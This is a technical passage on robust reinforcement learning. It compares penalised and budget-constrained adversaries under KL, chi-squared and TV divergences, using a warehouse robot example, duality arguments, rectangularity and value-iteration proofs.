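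KL and $\chi^2$ have the opposite weakness, because the adversary can only reweight next states that $P_0$ already allows. If the simulator is deterministic, each state and action has one possible next state, so every budget and penalty weight gives the ordinary, non-robust value. Similarly, if someone estimates $P_0$ from data in which a dangerous transition never occurred, the adversary cannot add that transition. These divergences suit a designer who trusts the model's list of possible outcomes and doubts only their probabilities.

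A natural remedy is to give the missing outcome a small nominal probability. How much this helps depends heavily on the form of the problem. Suppose that the ramp's model includes a fall, worth 0, with a chance of one in a million. The worst-case chance of a fall then becomes:

| Divergence | Budget $\rho=0.1$ | Penalty $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 in 84 | 1 in 183,000 |
| $\chi^2$ | 1 in 3,150 | 1 in 541,000 |
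| TV | 1 in 10 | certain |

Under a KL penalty, the adversary can multiply the odds of the fall by at most $e^{8.5/5}\approx5.5$, because the multiplier depends only on the gap in value and on $\lambda$, so a rare event stays rare. A KL budget has no such limit, because a large increase in a tiny probability adds little divergence, and here the adversary can make the fall about 12,000 times more likely. Smoothing the model in this way has a large effect under a KL budget and almost none under a KL or $\chi^2$ penalty of this size.

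Ghosh et al., who work with budgets, write that KL and $\chi^2$ are "not affected by rarely visited states" and count this as an advantage over TV. The table does not support this claim, least of all for KL. Work by He et al. also contradicts it. They construct constrained problems, for all three divergences, in which a crucial state is exponentially hard to reach in the nominal environment but is reached with substantial probability in the worst case.

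## How the penalty weight and the budget correspond in a single step

Under $\chi^2$, the penalised adversary with $\lambda=5$ raises the chance of a slip at the platform edge from 0.1 to 0.19. That change has a divergence of 0.09, so an adversary with a budget of 0.09 makes the same change. But the edge is worth 8.55 under the penalty and 8.1 under that budget, and the budget that gives 8.55 is 0.0225. The $\rho$ that corresponds to $\lambda=5$ therefore depends on whether the designer wants to match the adversary's behaviour or the resulting value. If the designer wants to match the robot's choice of action instead, there may be no such $\rho$.

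### Each value determines the other

The constrained dual in the previous section recovers the constrained value from the penalised one, and a similar formula runs in the opposite direction:

$$C_\rho(V)=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{R_\lambda(V)-\lambda\rho\big\},\qquad R_\lambda(V)=\inf_{\rho\ge0}\big\{C_\rho(V)+\lambda\rho\big\}.$$

The formula for $R_\lambda$ can be derived without duality theory. Suppose the penalised adversary first chooses a divergence limit $\rho$ and then the most harmful kernel within that limit. The expected value is then $C_\rho(V)$ and the penalty is at most $\lambda\rho$. Every kernel has some divergence, so minimising $C_\rho(V) + \lambda\rho$ over all $\rho$ covers every kernel and gives $R_\lambda(V)$.

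Half of the formula for $C_\rho$ is just as easy to prove. For a kernel within the budget, $\lambda(D_f-\rho)$ is at most zero, so $R_\lambda(V)-\lambda\rho$ can't exceed the expected value under that kernel. Every $\lambda$ therefore gives a lower bound on $C_\rho(V)$. It is harder to prove that the best of these bounds equals $C_\rho(V)$. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues prove this for f-divergences in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2011), and show that some finite $\lambda$ attains the best bound. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the conditions as $\rho>0$ and an $f$ that is continuous at 1.

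Mathematicians call such a pair of formulas a Legendre transform. On a plot of $C_\rho$ against $\rho$, the tangent with slope $-\lambda$ meets the vertical axis at $R_\lambda$. For the edge under $\chi^2$, the curve is $9-3\sqrt\rho$. At $\rho=0.09$ its height is 8.1 and its slope is $-5$, so the tangent meets the axis at $8.1+5\times0.09=8.55$.

The constrained value $C_\rho$ is convex in the budget $\rho$, so it falls more and more slowly as $\rho$ rises. Averaging the worst-case kernels for two budgets gives a kernel whose value is the average of the two constrained values. Because divergence is convex, this kernel fits within the average of the two budgets, and the adversary may find a kernel with an even lower value there.

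The penalised value $R_\lambda$ is concave and rises with $\lambda$. For each kernel $P$, $\mathbb E_P[V]+\lambda D_f(P\|P_0)$ is a straight line in $\lambda$, and $R_\lambda$ is the minimum of these lines at each $\lambda$. The slope of the lowest line is the divergence of the worst-case kernel at that $\lambda$, which never increases as $\lambda$ rises.

The penalised value approaches the nominal mean as $\lambda\to\infty$, and the constrained value does so as $\rho\to0$. As $\lambda\to0$, the penalised value falls towards $V_{\min}$, the value of the worst next state that the adversary can reach. The constrained value reaches $V_{\min}$ at a finite budget, which is $\log(1/p)$ under KL, $1/p-1$ under $\chi^2$ and $1-p$ under TV, where $p$ is the total nominal probability of the worst next states.

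### Matching by kernel and matching by value

Call $\lambda$ and $\rho$ matched by kernel if they give the same worst-case kernel, and matched by value if $R_\lambda(V)=C_\rho(V)$. In the picture, the kernel match is the point where the tangent touches the curve. For the value match, start where the tangent meets the vertical axis and go straight across to the curve. These are the matching budgets for the edge at $\lambda=5$:

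| Divergence | $\rho$ matched by kernel | $\rho$ matched by value |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.408 | 0.089 |
| $\chi^2$ | 0.09 | 0.0225 |
| TV | 0.9 or more | 0.45 |

The budget that gives the same value as the penalty is never larger than the budget that gives the same kernel. When the kernels are the same, the penalised value exceeds the constrained value by the penalty, so the budget has to shrink to make the values equal.

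A value match always exists for these three divergences, unless all the next states have the same value, in which case there is nothing to match. As the budget grows, the constrained value falls continuously from the mean to $V_{\min}$, so it passes through every penalised value. Finding a kernel match is even simpler in practice. One solves the penalised problem and uses the divergence of its worst-case kernel as the budget.

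Which match a designer needs depends on the purpose. Suppose the robot compares the edge with the ramp, which is worth 8.5 for certain. Under a $\chi^2$ budget, the edge is worth $9-3\sqrt\rho$, so the robot switches to the ramp once $\rho$ exceeds $1/36\approx0.028$. Under a $\chi^2$ penalty, the edge is worth $9-9/(4\lambda)$, so the robot switches once $\lambda$ falls below $4.5$. These two thresholds must match by value because the ramp is worth the same in both forms.

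Converting the budget of 1/36 by matching the worst-case kernel gives $\lambda=9$ instead. The edge is then worth 8.75, so a robot that was indifferent under the budget now clearly prefers the edge. Matching kernels suits a designer who wants the same stress test in both forms. If the aim is to reach the same decision against a safe alternative, matching values is the better choice.

### Why λ goes with the inverse square root of ρ

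Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of $V$ under $P_0$. Under $\chi^2$, the penalised adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by $1-(V(s')-\mathbb E_0[V])/(2\lambda)$, so the divergence of its kernel is

$$\mathbb E_0\left[\left(\frac{V-\mathbb E_0[V]}{2\lambda}\right)^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{4\lambda^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $\rho$ gives the match by kernel:

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt\rho}.$$

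For the match by value, the two deductions from the mean must be equal. The penalised form deducts $\sigma^2/(4\lambda)$ and the constrained form deducts $\sigma\sqrt\rho$, so

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma}{4\sqrt\rho}.$$

The factor of two arises because the penalised adversary lowers the expected return by $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, and the penalty then adds half of that back. At the edge with $\lambda=5$, the return drops by 0.9 and the penalty restores 0.45. Under a budget, the loss grows with the square root of $\rho$, so half the loss takes a quarter of the budget, 0.0225 instead of 0.09.

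Both formulas are exact as long as the linear reweighting makes no probability negative. For the edge, this condition holds for kernel-matched budgets up to 9. If the odds are swapped, so that the robot wins 10 with probability 0.1, it holds only for budgets up to 0.111.

Other smooth divergences follow the same rule when the adversary is weak. If $f''(1)>0$, the kernel match is approximately $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2f''(1)\rho}$, and the value match is half that. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) derives this multiplier for problems that minimise a cost. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) has the same expression for an investor who maximises a return. Both papers assume that $f'(1)=0$, which $t\log t$ does not satisfy, but subtracting a multiple of $t-1$ from $f$ makes the slope at 1 zero without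 changing the divergence between two distributions.

Under KL, $f''(1)=1$ and the rule becomes $\rho\approx\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$. At the edge with $\lambda=50$, it gives 0.0018, close to the exact budget of 0.0020. With $\lambda=5$, it gives 0.18, less than half the exact 0.408, so it is better to compute the divergence directly at that value of $\lambda$.

The paper by Gotoh and colleagues mistakenly omits $f''(1)$ from its formula for the worst-case distribution, which matters to anyone implementing the method of matching the penalty weight to the budget. The formula is correct for the paper's own version of $\chi^2$, which is half the one used here. With $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ and a budget of 0.09, however, it gives a slip probability of 0.227, and the resulting kernel has a divergence of 0.18, twice the budget. The paper's formula for the worst-case cost includes $f''(1)$ and is correct.

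Yang and colleagues instead write that $\lambda$ plays a role similar to that of $1/\rho$, based on a comparison of bounds on the number of samples needed under $\chi^2$. The lower bound for the constrained form contains a factor $1/\rho$ up to a cap. Over part of its range, the bound for the penalised form grows in proportion to $\lambda$, also up to a cap. This comparison concerns how hard it is to learn under each form, and doesn't show that the two forms give the same kernels or values.

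Using $1/\rho$ as a conversion rule would be misleading. The kernel match pairs $\lambda=5$ with $\rho=0.09$. If $\lambda$ is halved to 2.5, the $1/\rho$ rule doubles the budget to 0.18, but the kernel match is 0.36. At $\lambda=2.5$ the adversary cuts the edge's expected return to 7.2, while a budget of 0.18 lets it cut the return only to 7.73. The rule also has the wrong units, since $\lambda$ is an amount of reward and $1/\rho$ is a pure number. The conversion needs the standard deviation $\sigma$, which is measured in units of reward.

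The conversion also varies across state–action pairs because it depends on $\sigma$. A penalty weight of 5 matches a budget of 0.09 for a kernel with $\sigma=3$, but 0.01 for one with $\sigma=1$. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by writing the radius as a function of both the risk parameter and the random variable being evaluated. A single $\lambda$ therefore gives the adversary a larger budget where the next-state values are widely spread than where they are nearly equal, whereas a single $\rho$ gives it the same budget everywhere.

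A designer can also use a penalty and a budget together. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) derives a dual for an objective with both. If they use the same divergence, the budget's multiplier adds to the penalty weight. At the edge under $\chi^2$, with $\lambda=5$ and a budget of 0.04, keeping the adversary within the budget requires a total weight of 7.5 on the divergence, so the budget's multiplier is 2.5. If the budget is above 0.09, the penalty alone keeps the adversary within it, and the budget has no effect.

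### TV: the penalty skips most of the kernels

For the edge under TV, the two values are

$$C_\rho=\max\{9-10\rho,\,0\},\qquad R_\lambda=\min\{9,\,0.9\lambda\}.$$

A value match is easy to find. Every $\lambda$ between 0 and 10 has the same value as $\rho=0.9-0.09\lambda$.

A budget $\rho$ and a penalty weight $\lambda$ cannot always be matched by the kernel the adversary chooses. As $\rho$ grows from 0 to 0.9, the budgeted adversary raises the slip probability continuously from 0.1 to 1. The penalised adversary keeps the nominal value of 0.1 when $\lambda$ is above 10 and jumps to 1 when $\lambda$ is below 10. At exactly 10, every slip probability from 0.1 to 1 is equally good for it, so no $\lambda$ singles out a slip probability of 0.2.

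The tangent picture shows why. The TV curve is a straight line with slope $-10$ down to $\rho=0.9$ and is flat after that, so a line with slope $-5$ can touch it only at the corner, and a line with slope $-12$ only at $\rho=0$. Under KL and $\chi^2$, the curve bends throughout and is vertical at $\rho=0$, so each finite $\lambda$ above a certain level gives a line that touches it at a different point, never at $\rho=0$. Gotoh and colleagues trace the difference to the effect of the first small change in the kernel. The worst-case loss starts out proportional to $\sqrt\rho$ and the standard deviation for a smooth divergence, but to $\rho$ and the gap between the best and worst outcomes for TV.

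With more possible next states, the TV penalty can produce more distinct kernels. Suppose the robot can also scrape along the edge and arrive late, for a total return of 6, and that returns of 10, 6 and 0 have nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ between 6 and 10, the adversary turns all the clean successes into falls but leaves the late arrivals alone, so a fall has probability 0.8. With $\lambda$ below 6, it makes a fall certain. Varying $\lambda$ now gives three kernels, apart from ties, while varying the budget still gives a continuous range. Each jump between kernels is as large as the nominal probability of the states whose probability the adversary moves to the fall. In a problem with many next states of different values and small probabilities, the jumps may be too small to matter.

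Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study the KL case in a continuous-time economic model and warn that the transform pair doesn't ensure a unique budget for each weight or a unique weight for each budget. Both kinds of ambiguity occur with TV, where the weight $\lambda=10$ matches every budget from 0 to 0.9, and the budget 0.9 matches every weight from 0 to 10.

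### Every choice made under a budget is available under a penalty

So far the distribution of $V$ has been fixed, but a designer mostly cares about which action the robot takes, and each action has its own distribution of outcomes. $R_\lambda(a)$ and $C_\rho(a)$ denote the robust values of action $a$, including any immediate reward.

Suppose that $a$ is optimal for some budget $\rho>0$. Let $\lambda$ be the multiplier that attains the best bound for $a$, so that $C_\rho(a)=R_\lambda(a)-\lambda\rho$. For any other action $b$, the same $\lambda$ gives a lower bound that need not be the best one. Therefore

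$$R_\lambda(b)-\lambda\rho\ \le\ C_\rho(b)\ \le\ C_\rho(a)\ =\ R_\lambda(a)-\lambda\rho.$$

Adding $\lambda\rho$ to both ends gives $R_\lambda(b)\le R_\lambda(a)$. So $a$ is also optimal under the penalty weight $\lambda$.

The multiplier can be zero, which happens when the budget is large enough for the adversary to force the worst-case outcome of $a$. Any sufficiently small positive $\lambda$ then also works, unless another action ties with $a$ for the best worst-case outcome.

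Hansen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL. Their decision maker commits to a plan at the start, and their budget limits the discounted entropy of the whole future, so their argument has the same structure as one for a single step. Ben-Tal and colleagues use the same fact to compute solutions. Their reformulated problem maximises over the decision and the multiplier together, so solving the constrained problem also produces a penalty weight under which the same decision is optimal.

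### Some choices made under a penalty are unavailable under any budget

With only two actions, the converse also holds. If $b$ is worse than $a$ at every budget, then $C_\rho(b)+\lambda\rho$ is below $C_\rho(a)+\lambda\rho$ for every $\rho$. The minimum over $\rho$ is therefore lower for $b$ than for $a$, so $b$ is also worse under every penalty weight.

Three actions are enough to break it. Action A pays 1 for certain. Action B pays 0.4 or 2.4 at even odds, and action C pays 0 or 4 at even odds. Under $\chi^2$, their values are:

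| Action | Mean | Standard deviation | Value at $\lambda=1.1$ | Value at $\rho=0.171$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 1 | **1.173** | 0.986 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.091 | **1.173** |

B is best at a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1.1$ and at every other $\lambda$ between 0.625 and 1.25. A is best below that range and C is best above it.

The robot does not choose B at any budget. Up to $\rho=1$, the constrained values of B and C are $1.4-\sqrt\rho$ and $2-2\sqrt\rho$. C is better than B when $\sqrt\rho<0.6$, and A is better than B when $\sqrt\rho>0.4$. These ranges overlap, so at least one of A and C is always better than B. Beyond $\rho=1$, the adversary can make the low payment certain, and A is clearly the best option. As the budget grows, the robot switches directly from C to A at $\rho=0.25$.

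The last column of the table shows that equal values don't guarantee equal choices. A budget of about 0.171 gives the same optimal value as $\lambda=1.1$, but the robot chooses C instead. One reason Tang and colleagues give for using the penalised form is that its robust value equals the constrained one when the regulariser is properly chosen. The example is consistent with that claim, but the claim doesn't guarantee that both forms lead to the same action.

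The disagreement arises because the penalised adversary uses a different amount of divergence on each action, whereas under a budget the divergence is the same for both. At $\lambda=1.1$ the penalised adversary uses 0.207 on B and 0.826 on C, whose outcomes are more spread out. The penalty trades the mean against the variance, and the budget trades it against the standard deviation. When the mean is plotted against the standard deviation, the straight line from A to C is at 1.5 where B lies, so B's mean of 1.4 is below it. When the mean is plotted against the variance, the line is at 1.25 and B is above it.

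B is a reasonable compromise for a designer who doesn't know the right budget. Whatever the budget, it falls short of the best action by at most 0.6, whereas A falls short by 1 if the model is exactly right and C falls short by 1 if the adversary is unconstrained. If the designer does know the right budget, either A or C has a strictly better worst case than B.

### When the converse can be rescued

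According to Hansen and colleagues, every penalised choice is also a constrained one if the value is the same whether the designer maximises first or the adversary minimises first.

The three actions violate this condition. We treat the even odds as a single coin toss on which all three payments depend, with heads giving the higher payment. If the designer commits to an action first, the best penalised value at $\lambda=1.1$ is 1.173. If the adversary commits to a bias first, its best choice is a 1/4 probability of heads. A and C then both pay 1 on average, B pays 0.9, and the penalty adds $1.1\times0.25=0.275$, so the designer's best penalised value is 1.275. The designer therefore gains about 0.10 by moving second.

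The formula for $R_\lambda$ fails by the same amount when it includes the choice of action. Let $K(\rho)$ be the constrained value of the best action at budget $\rho$. The minimum of $K(\rho)+1.1\rho$ is 1.275, at $\rho=0.25$, but the true penalised optimum is 1.173. The formula for $C_\rho$ still holds, because it only requires swapping two maximisations.

The robot can close the gap by randomising. If it takes A and C half the time each, it averages 0.5 on tails and 2.5 on heads, which is better than B in both cases. If the adversary must fix the coin's bias before the robot draws its action, the best mixture takes C with probability 0.55 and reaches the full 1.275. That mixture is also optimal at $\rho=0.25$, so the penalised choice again has a matching budget.

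This remedy works only if the adversary biases a single coin shared by all the actions. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the adversary biases a separate coin for each action, so the value of a mixture is only the weighted average of its actions' values. Mixing A and C at $\lambda=1.1$ then gives at most 1.091, and B remains the best choice at 1.173.

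## Extending both formulations over many steps

In a single step, the next-state values $V$ are fixed numbers. Over many steps they depend on what the adversary does later, so the values and the worst-case kernel have to be found together. Write $C^{s,a}_\rho(V)$ and $R^{s,a}_\lambda(V)$ for the constrained and penalised one-step values when the nominal distribution is $P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)$. The two robust Bellman operators are then

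$$(\mathcal T_\rho V)(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,C^{s,a}_\rho(V)\big\},\qquad(\mathcal T_\lambda V)(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,R^{s,a}_\lambda(V)\big\}.$$

Each operator has exactly one fixed point, the $V$ that an update leaves unchanged. This $V$ is the optimal robust value, and no adversary or policy can improve on it by planning over the whole future.

### Each update shrinks the error by γ

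Raising a next-state value never lowers $C_\rho$ or $R_\lambda$, and adding a constant $c$ to every next-state value adds $c$ to both. The second property holds for $R_\lambda$ because the penalty depends on $P$ but not on $V$.

Suppose that two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. Then $V\le W+\varepsilon$ everywhere, so $R_\lambda(V)\le R_\lambda(W+\varepsilon)=R_\lambda(W)+\varepsilon$. The same argument with $V$ and $W$ swapped shows that the two one-step values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Discounting reduces this to $\gamma\varepsilon$, and taking the best action cannot widen the gap. The proof for $C_\rho$ is identical, so both operators satisfy

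$$\|\mathcal T V-\mathcal T W\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|V-W\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute difference over states. An operator with this property is a $\gamma$-contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

Zhang and colleagues give this proof for a general class of penalties that includes the hard constraint. Yang and colleagues instead compare the two minimisations one kernel at a time, so the penalty is the same on both sides and cancels.

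If the model is known, planning is therefore ordinary value iteration with a robust one-step formula applied in each round. At $\gamma=0.99$, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 takes at most 917 rounds. If each round is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the final error is at most about $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

### One kernel and one deterministic policy suffice

With the policy $\pi$ fixed, let $W$ be the fixed point of the penalised update that averages over $\pi$'s actions instead of choosing the best one. If the adversary always uses the kernel that solves the one-step problems for $W$, then $W$ satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation with reward $r+\lambda\gamma D_f$, so it equals the penalised return under that kernel.

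No other adversary can push the return lower, even one that changes its kernel over time or in response to the history. Because $W$ uses the minimum at each step, any choice of kernels satisfies

$$W(s_t)\le\mathbb E\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\gamma D_f+\gamma W(s_{t+1})\,\big|\,s_t\big].$$

Chaining $T$ of these inequalities bounds $W(s_0)$ by the penalised return over $T$ steps plus a remainder of order $\gamma^T$, which vanishes as $T$ grows. So $W=V^\pi_\lambda$, and a single stationary kernel attains the worst case.

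Let $V^*$ be the fixed point of $\mathcal T_\lambda$, and let $\pi^*$ take a maximising action in each state. $V^*$ is also the fixed point for $\pi^*$, so this deterministic, stationary policy achieves $V^*$. No policy does better, even if it randomises or depends on the past. To prove this, let the adversary commit to the kernel that is worst for $V^*$ at every state–action pair, including pairs that $\pi^*$ never uses. Then no action in any state $s$ gives more than $V^*(s)$, and chaining the inequalities as before bounds every policy's value by $V^*$. The same proof works for the constrained form if we delete the penalty terms and restrict $P$ to the budget.

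It follows that the order of commitment doesn't matter. The proof needs $(s,a)$-rectangularity when it assembles one kernel from separate choices at every pair.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same theorem by solving an $h$-step problem backwards from the last step and then letting $h$ grow. The infinite sum of penalties causes no difficulty, because an adversary can return to the nominal kernel after $h$ steps and incur no further penalty, and the rewards after that point add at most $\gamma^h/(1-\gamma)$. With a finite number of steps, however, the worst-case kernel usually depends on how many steps remain.

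### Why the penalty needs a discount

In $\mathcal T_\lambda$, the discount factor multiplies both the next-state value and the penalty. A departure from the nominal model at step $t$ therefore adds $\gamma^{t+1}\lambda D_f$ to the total, and the first reward it affects, at step $t+1$, has the same weight. The adversary faces the same trade-off at every step, so its best kernel need not change over time.

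An undiscounted penalty would upset this balance, because a departure at step $t$ would be penalised as if the weight were $\lambda/\gamma^{t+1}$. With $\lambda=5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this weight rises from 5.6 at step 0 to 15.9 at step 10, so the adversary would concentrate its changes in the early steps. Discounting the penalty by $\gamma^t$ instead of $\gamma^{t+1}$ is harmless, since it only replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda/\gamma$.

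### A chain with two states

In a proof about sample sizes, Yang and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand. State $s_0$ gives a reward of 1 per step, and the process stays there with probability $p$. Otherwise it moves to a second state, where it remains forever and receives no reward. There is only one action, so the adversary makes the only choice, the probability $q$ of staying in $s_0$.

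The second state is worth 0. Under $\chi^2$, the variance of the next-state value from $s_0$ is $p(1-p)V^2$, where $V$ is the value of $s_0$. The penalised Bellman equation and the adversary's choice are

$$V=1+\gamma\Big[pV-\frac{p(1-p)V^2}{4\lambda}\Big],\qquad q=p-\frac{p(1-p)V}{2\lambda},$$

and solving the quadratic gives

$$V=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma p)+\sqrt{(1-\gamma p)^2+\gamma p(1-p)/\lambda}}.$$

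With $p=0.9$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=5$, the nominal value is $1/(1-0.81)=5.263$ and the penalised value is 4.777. The adversary lowers the persistence probability from 0.9 to 0.857.

The penalised value is the expected return under the worst-case kernel plus the total discounted penalty. The expected return is $1/(1-0.9\times0.857)=4.373$. The divergence at $s_0$ is $(0.043)^2/0.09=0.0205$, so each discounted visit adds a penalty of $5\times0.9\times0.0205=0.0924$. Each visit to $s_0$ gives a reward of 1, so the discounted number of visits is also 4.373, and the penalties add up to 0.404. The penalised value is therefore $4.373+0.404=4.777$.

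In a single step under $\chi^2$, the penalty adds back exactly half of what the adversary takes away. Here it adds back only 45% of the 0.890 lost, because the adversary's later changes have already reduced the value at stake in each step.

These formulas hold when $q$ is nonnegative, which requires $\lambda\ge0.084$. For smaller $\lambda$, the adversary ends the process after one reward, and the value is $1+8.1\lambda$.

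In the chain, the worst-case kernel also depends on the time remaining. The adversary sets $q$ to 0.891 when one reward remains and to 0.884 when two remain. As the horizon grows, $q$ approaches 0.857.

Value iteration converges faster here than the general contraction bound guarantees. Starting from zero, the error after ten rounds is 0.40, while the bound is 1.67. Near the solution, each round multiplies the error by $\gamma q=0.771$, compared with $\gamma p=0.81$ without an adversary. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a ten-state chain, where the error initially fell slightly faster for smaller $\lambda$.

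A longer horizon strengthens the penalised adversary because more future reward depends on staying in $s_0$, while the penalty per unit of divergence is unchanged. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda$ still at 5, the adversary lowers the persistence probability to 0.836, and the penalised value falls 23% below the nominal one instead of 9%. A constrained adversary with a budget of 0.0205 would choose 0.857 at either discount factor. Someone who lengthens the planning horizon therefore has to reconsider $\lambda$, even if the model is no less accurate than before.

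### A budget shared by all the actions in a state

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study $s$-rectangular budgets of the form $\sum_a D_f(P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|P_0(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\kappa$. The update becomes

$$(\mathcal T_\kappa V)(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{P_s}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big],$$

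where $\pi_s$ is a distribution over actions and $P_s$ collects the next-state distributions for all actions in state $s$. This is still a $\gamma$-contraction and some stationary policy is still optimal, but every optimal policy may have to randomise.

Suppose the warehouse platform has a left and a right edge, each worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, while the ramp is worth 8.5 for certain. If the robot always takes the left edge, the adversary uses its whole budget there. If the robot tosses a coin, the adversary must split the budget before it knows the result. Under $\chi^2$, the most harmful split lowers the mean of 9 by $3\sqrt\kappa\,\|\pi_s\|_2$, where $\|\pi_s\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities. This length is 1 for a fixed choice and 0.707 for a coin toss.

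| Adversary's $\chi^2$ budget | Always left | Coin toss between edges | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 for each action separately | 8.40 | 8.40 | **8.50** |
| 0.04 shared by the three actions | 8.40 | **8.58** | 8.50 |
| 0.12 shared by the three actions | 7.96 | 8.27 | **8.50** |

Ho and colleagues argue that $s$-rectangular sets make the model less conservative and usually lead to better policies when the set is estimated from data. The last row shows that this depends on how the shared budget is scaled. A total of 0.12 is three times 0.04, so the adversary can do everything it could with separate budgets and can also concentrate it all on one action. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* uses this larger scaling, multiplying the budget by the number of actions. A comparison of the two kinds of rectangularity at "the same radius" can therefore favour either one.

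A penalty can have the same effect if it applies to the adversary's changes to every action in the state, whether or not the robot takes it. An action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ then has an effective weight of $\lambda/\pi(a\mid s)$, so changes to rarely used actions are penalised more heavily. With $\lambda=5$, one edge is worth 8.55 and the coin toss 8.775. The standard form penalises only changes to the action taken, so randomising never raises the value.

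### Planning with a shared budget

The new update is harder to compute because the actions can no longer be treated separately. General-purpose solvers can handle it, but they are slow. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2022), in *Robust φ-Divergence MDPs*, show how to separate the actions again. The minimax theorem lets the adversary move first, so its task is to make the best action's value as low as possible. Their algorithm guesses a level $\beta$ and calculates, for each action, the smallest divergence that lowers its value to $\beta$. If these divergences sum to no more than $\kappa$, the adversary can reach $\beta$, and the next guess is lower. Otherwise the next guess is higher.

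Under $\chi^2$, each of the two edges needs a divergence of $((9-\beta)/3)^2$ for a guess $\beta$. The ramp cannot fall below 8.5, so the search starts between 8.5 and 9. A guess of 8.75 needs a total divergence of 0.014 and a guess of 8.625 needs 0.031, both within the limit $\kappa=0.04$. A guess of 8.5625 is too low because it needs 0.043. The guesses converge to 8.576, the value of the coin toss.

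The smallest divergence for one action is a problem with one unknown per next state. For KL, it reduces to a search over a single number $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\alpha\ge0}\Big\{-\alpha\beta-\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{-\alpha b}\big]\Big\},$$

where $b(s')=r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')$. This is the one-step constrained problem turned round, with the value given and the budget unknown, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $1/\lambda$. For TV and $\chi^2$, sorting the next states by value gives an exact answer.

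An ordinary update with $S$ states and $A$ actions takes time proportional to $S^2A$. Apart from factors that depend on the required accuracy, the shared KL budget multiplies this by $\log A$, and TV and $\chi^2$ multiply it by $\log S$. Tests on randomly generated problems compared this method with MOSEK, a commercial solver. With 300 states and 300 actions, a KL update took 0.18 seconds, compared with 216 for MOSEK. A $\chi^2$ update took 0.026 seconds, compared with 1.9. The gain was smaller for $\chi^2$ because MOSEK handles quadratic problems much better than exponential ones. The tests did not measure whether the resulting policies are better.

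### Penalising hidden factors

Under both kinds of rectangularity, the adversary's choices in different states are independent. According to Ho and colleagues, Grand-Clément and co-authors proved in 2024 that these are essentially the only two structures that permit dynamic programming for every reward function. A model that links choices across states can therefore permit dynamic programming only if it restricts the rewards.

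Tang and colleagues do this with a linear structure. They assume that every next-state distribution is a mixture of $d$ hidden factors,

$$P_0(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu^0_i(s'),$$

where the known weights $\phi_i(s,a)$ are non-negative and sum to one, and each factor $\mu^0_i$ is a distribution over next states. The adversary may replace the factors but not the weights, and the penalty is $\lambda\sum_i\phi_i(s,a)D_f(\mu_i\|\mu^0_i)$. The score of an action in a state is then its reward plus a weighted average of $d$ robust one-step values, one for each factor.

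Dynamic programming still works because the reward depends only on the current state and action. The adversary therefore minimises the same next-state values at every state–action pair. The weight $\phi_i(s,a)$ multiplies both the expected value and the penalty, so it does not affect which replacement for factor $i$ is worst. The same replacement is therefore worst at every pair, and the planner solves $d$ small problems instead of one for each pair.

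Suppose the robot's run along the edge is an equal mixture of a dry-floor factor, under which it always succeeds, and a wet-floor factor, under which it falls one time in five. The overall chance of a fall is still 0.1. Under $\chi^2$ with $\lambda=5$, the adversary raises the wet-floor chance to 0.36 and leaves the dry-floor factor alone. The overall chance becomes 0.18, and the edge is worth 8.6. Without the factors, the chance would be 0.19 and the value 8.55. The difference is small here, but for the same $\lambda$ the factor structure never lowers the robust value, because it removes some kernels from the adversary's choices and, since f-divergences are convex, never reduces the penalty on those that remain.

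The main benefit is consistency, because an adversary that makes the wet floor more slippery must do so on every route that uses that factor. How far this excludes unrealistic kernels depends on the features. With a separate factor for every state–action pair, the model is $(s,a)$-rectangular again. Using only a few factors requires a handful of next-state distributions to describe the whole environment, which is a strong assumption for a robot whose next position depends on its current one.

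Tang's group uses a fixed number of steps and no discounting, so they work backward from the last step instead of using the contraction argument. They prove that a deterministic policy is optimal. They also call it stationary, although it generally uses a different rule at each step.

### Long-run average reward

Some tasks have no natural end and no reason to prefer early rewards, so the designer may care about the average reward per step. Setting $\gamma=1$ removes the contraction, and a solution may not exist. The robust Bellman equation becomes

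$$\mathcal T(u)=u+g\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the robust operator without discounting, $g$ is the long-run average (the gain), $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $u$ measures how much better it is to start in one state than another. A solution of this kind has a constant gain, meaning that the average is the same from every starting state.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while working and, in the nominal model, never jams. If it starts jammed, it earns nothing until it frees itself, which happens with probability 0.1 per step. Its long-run average reward in this model is 1 from either state, because every jam eventually ends.

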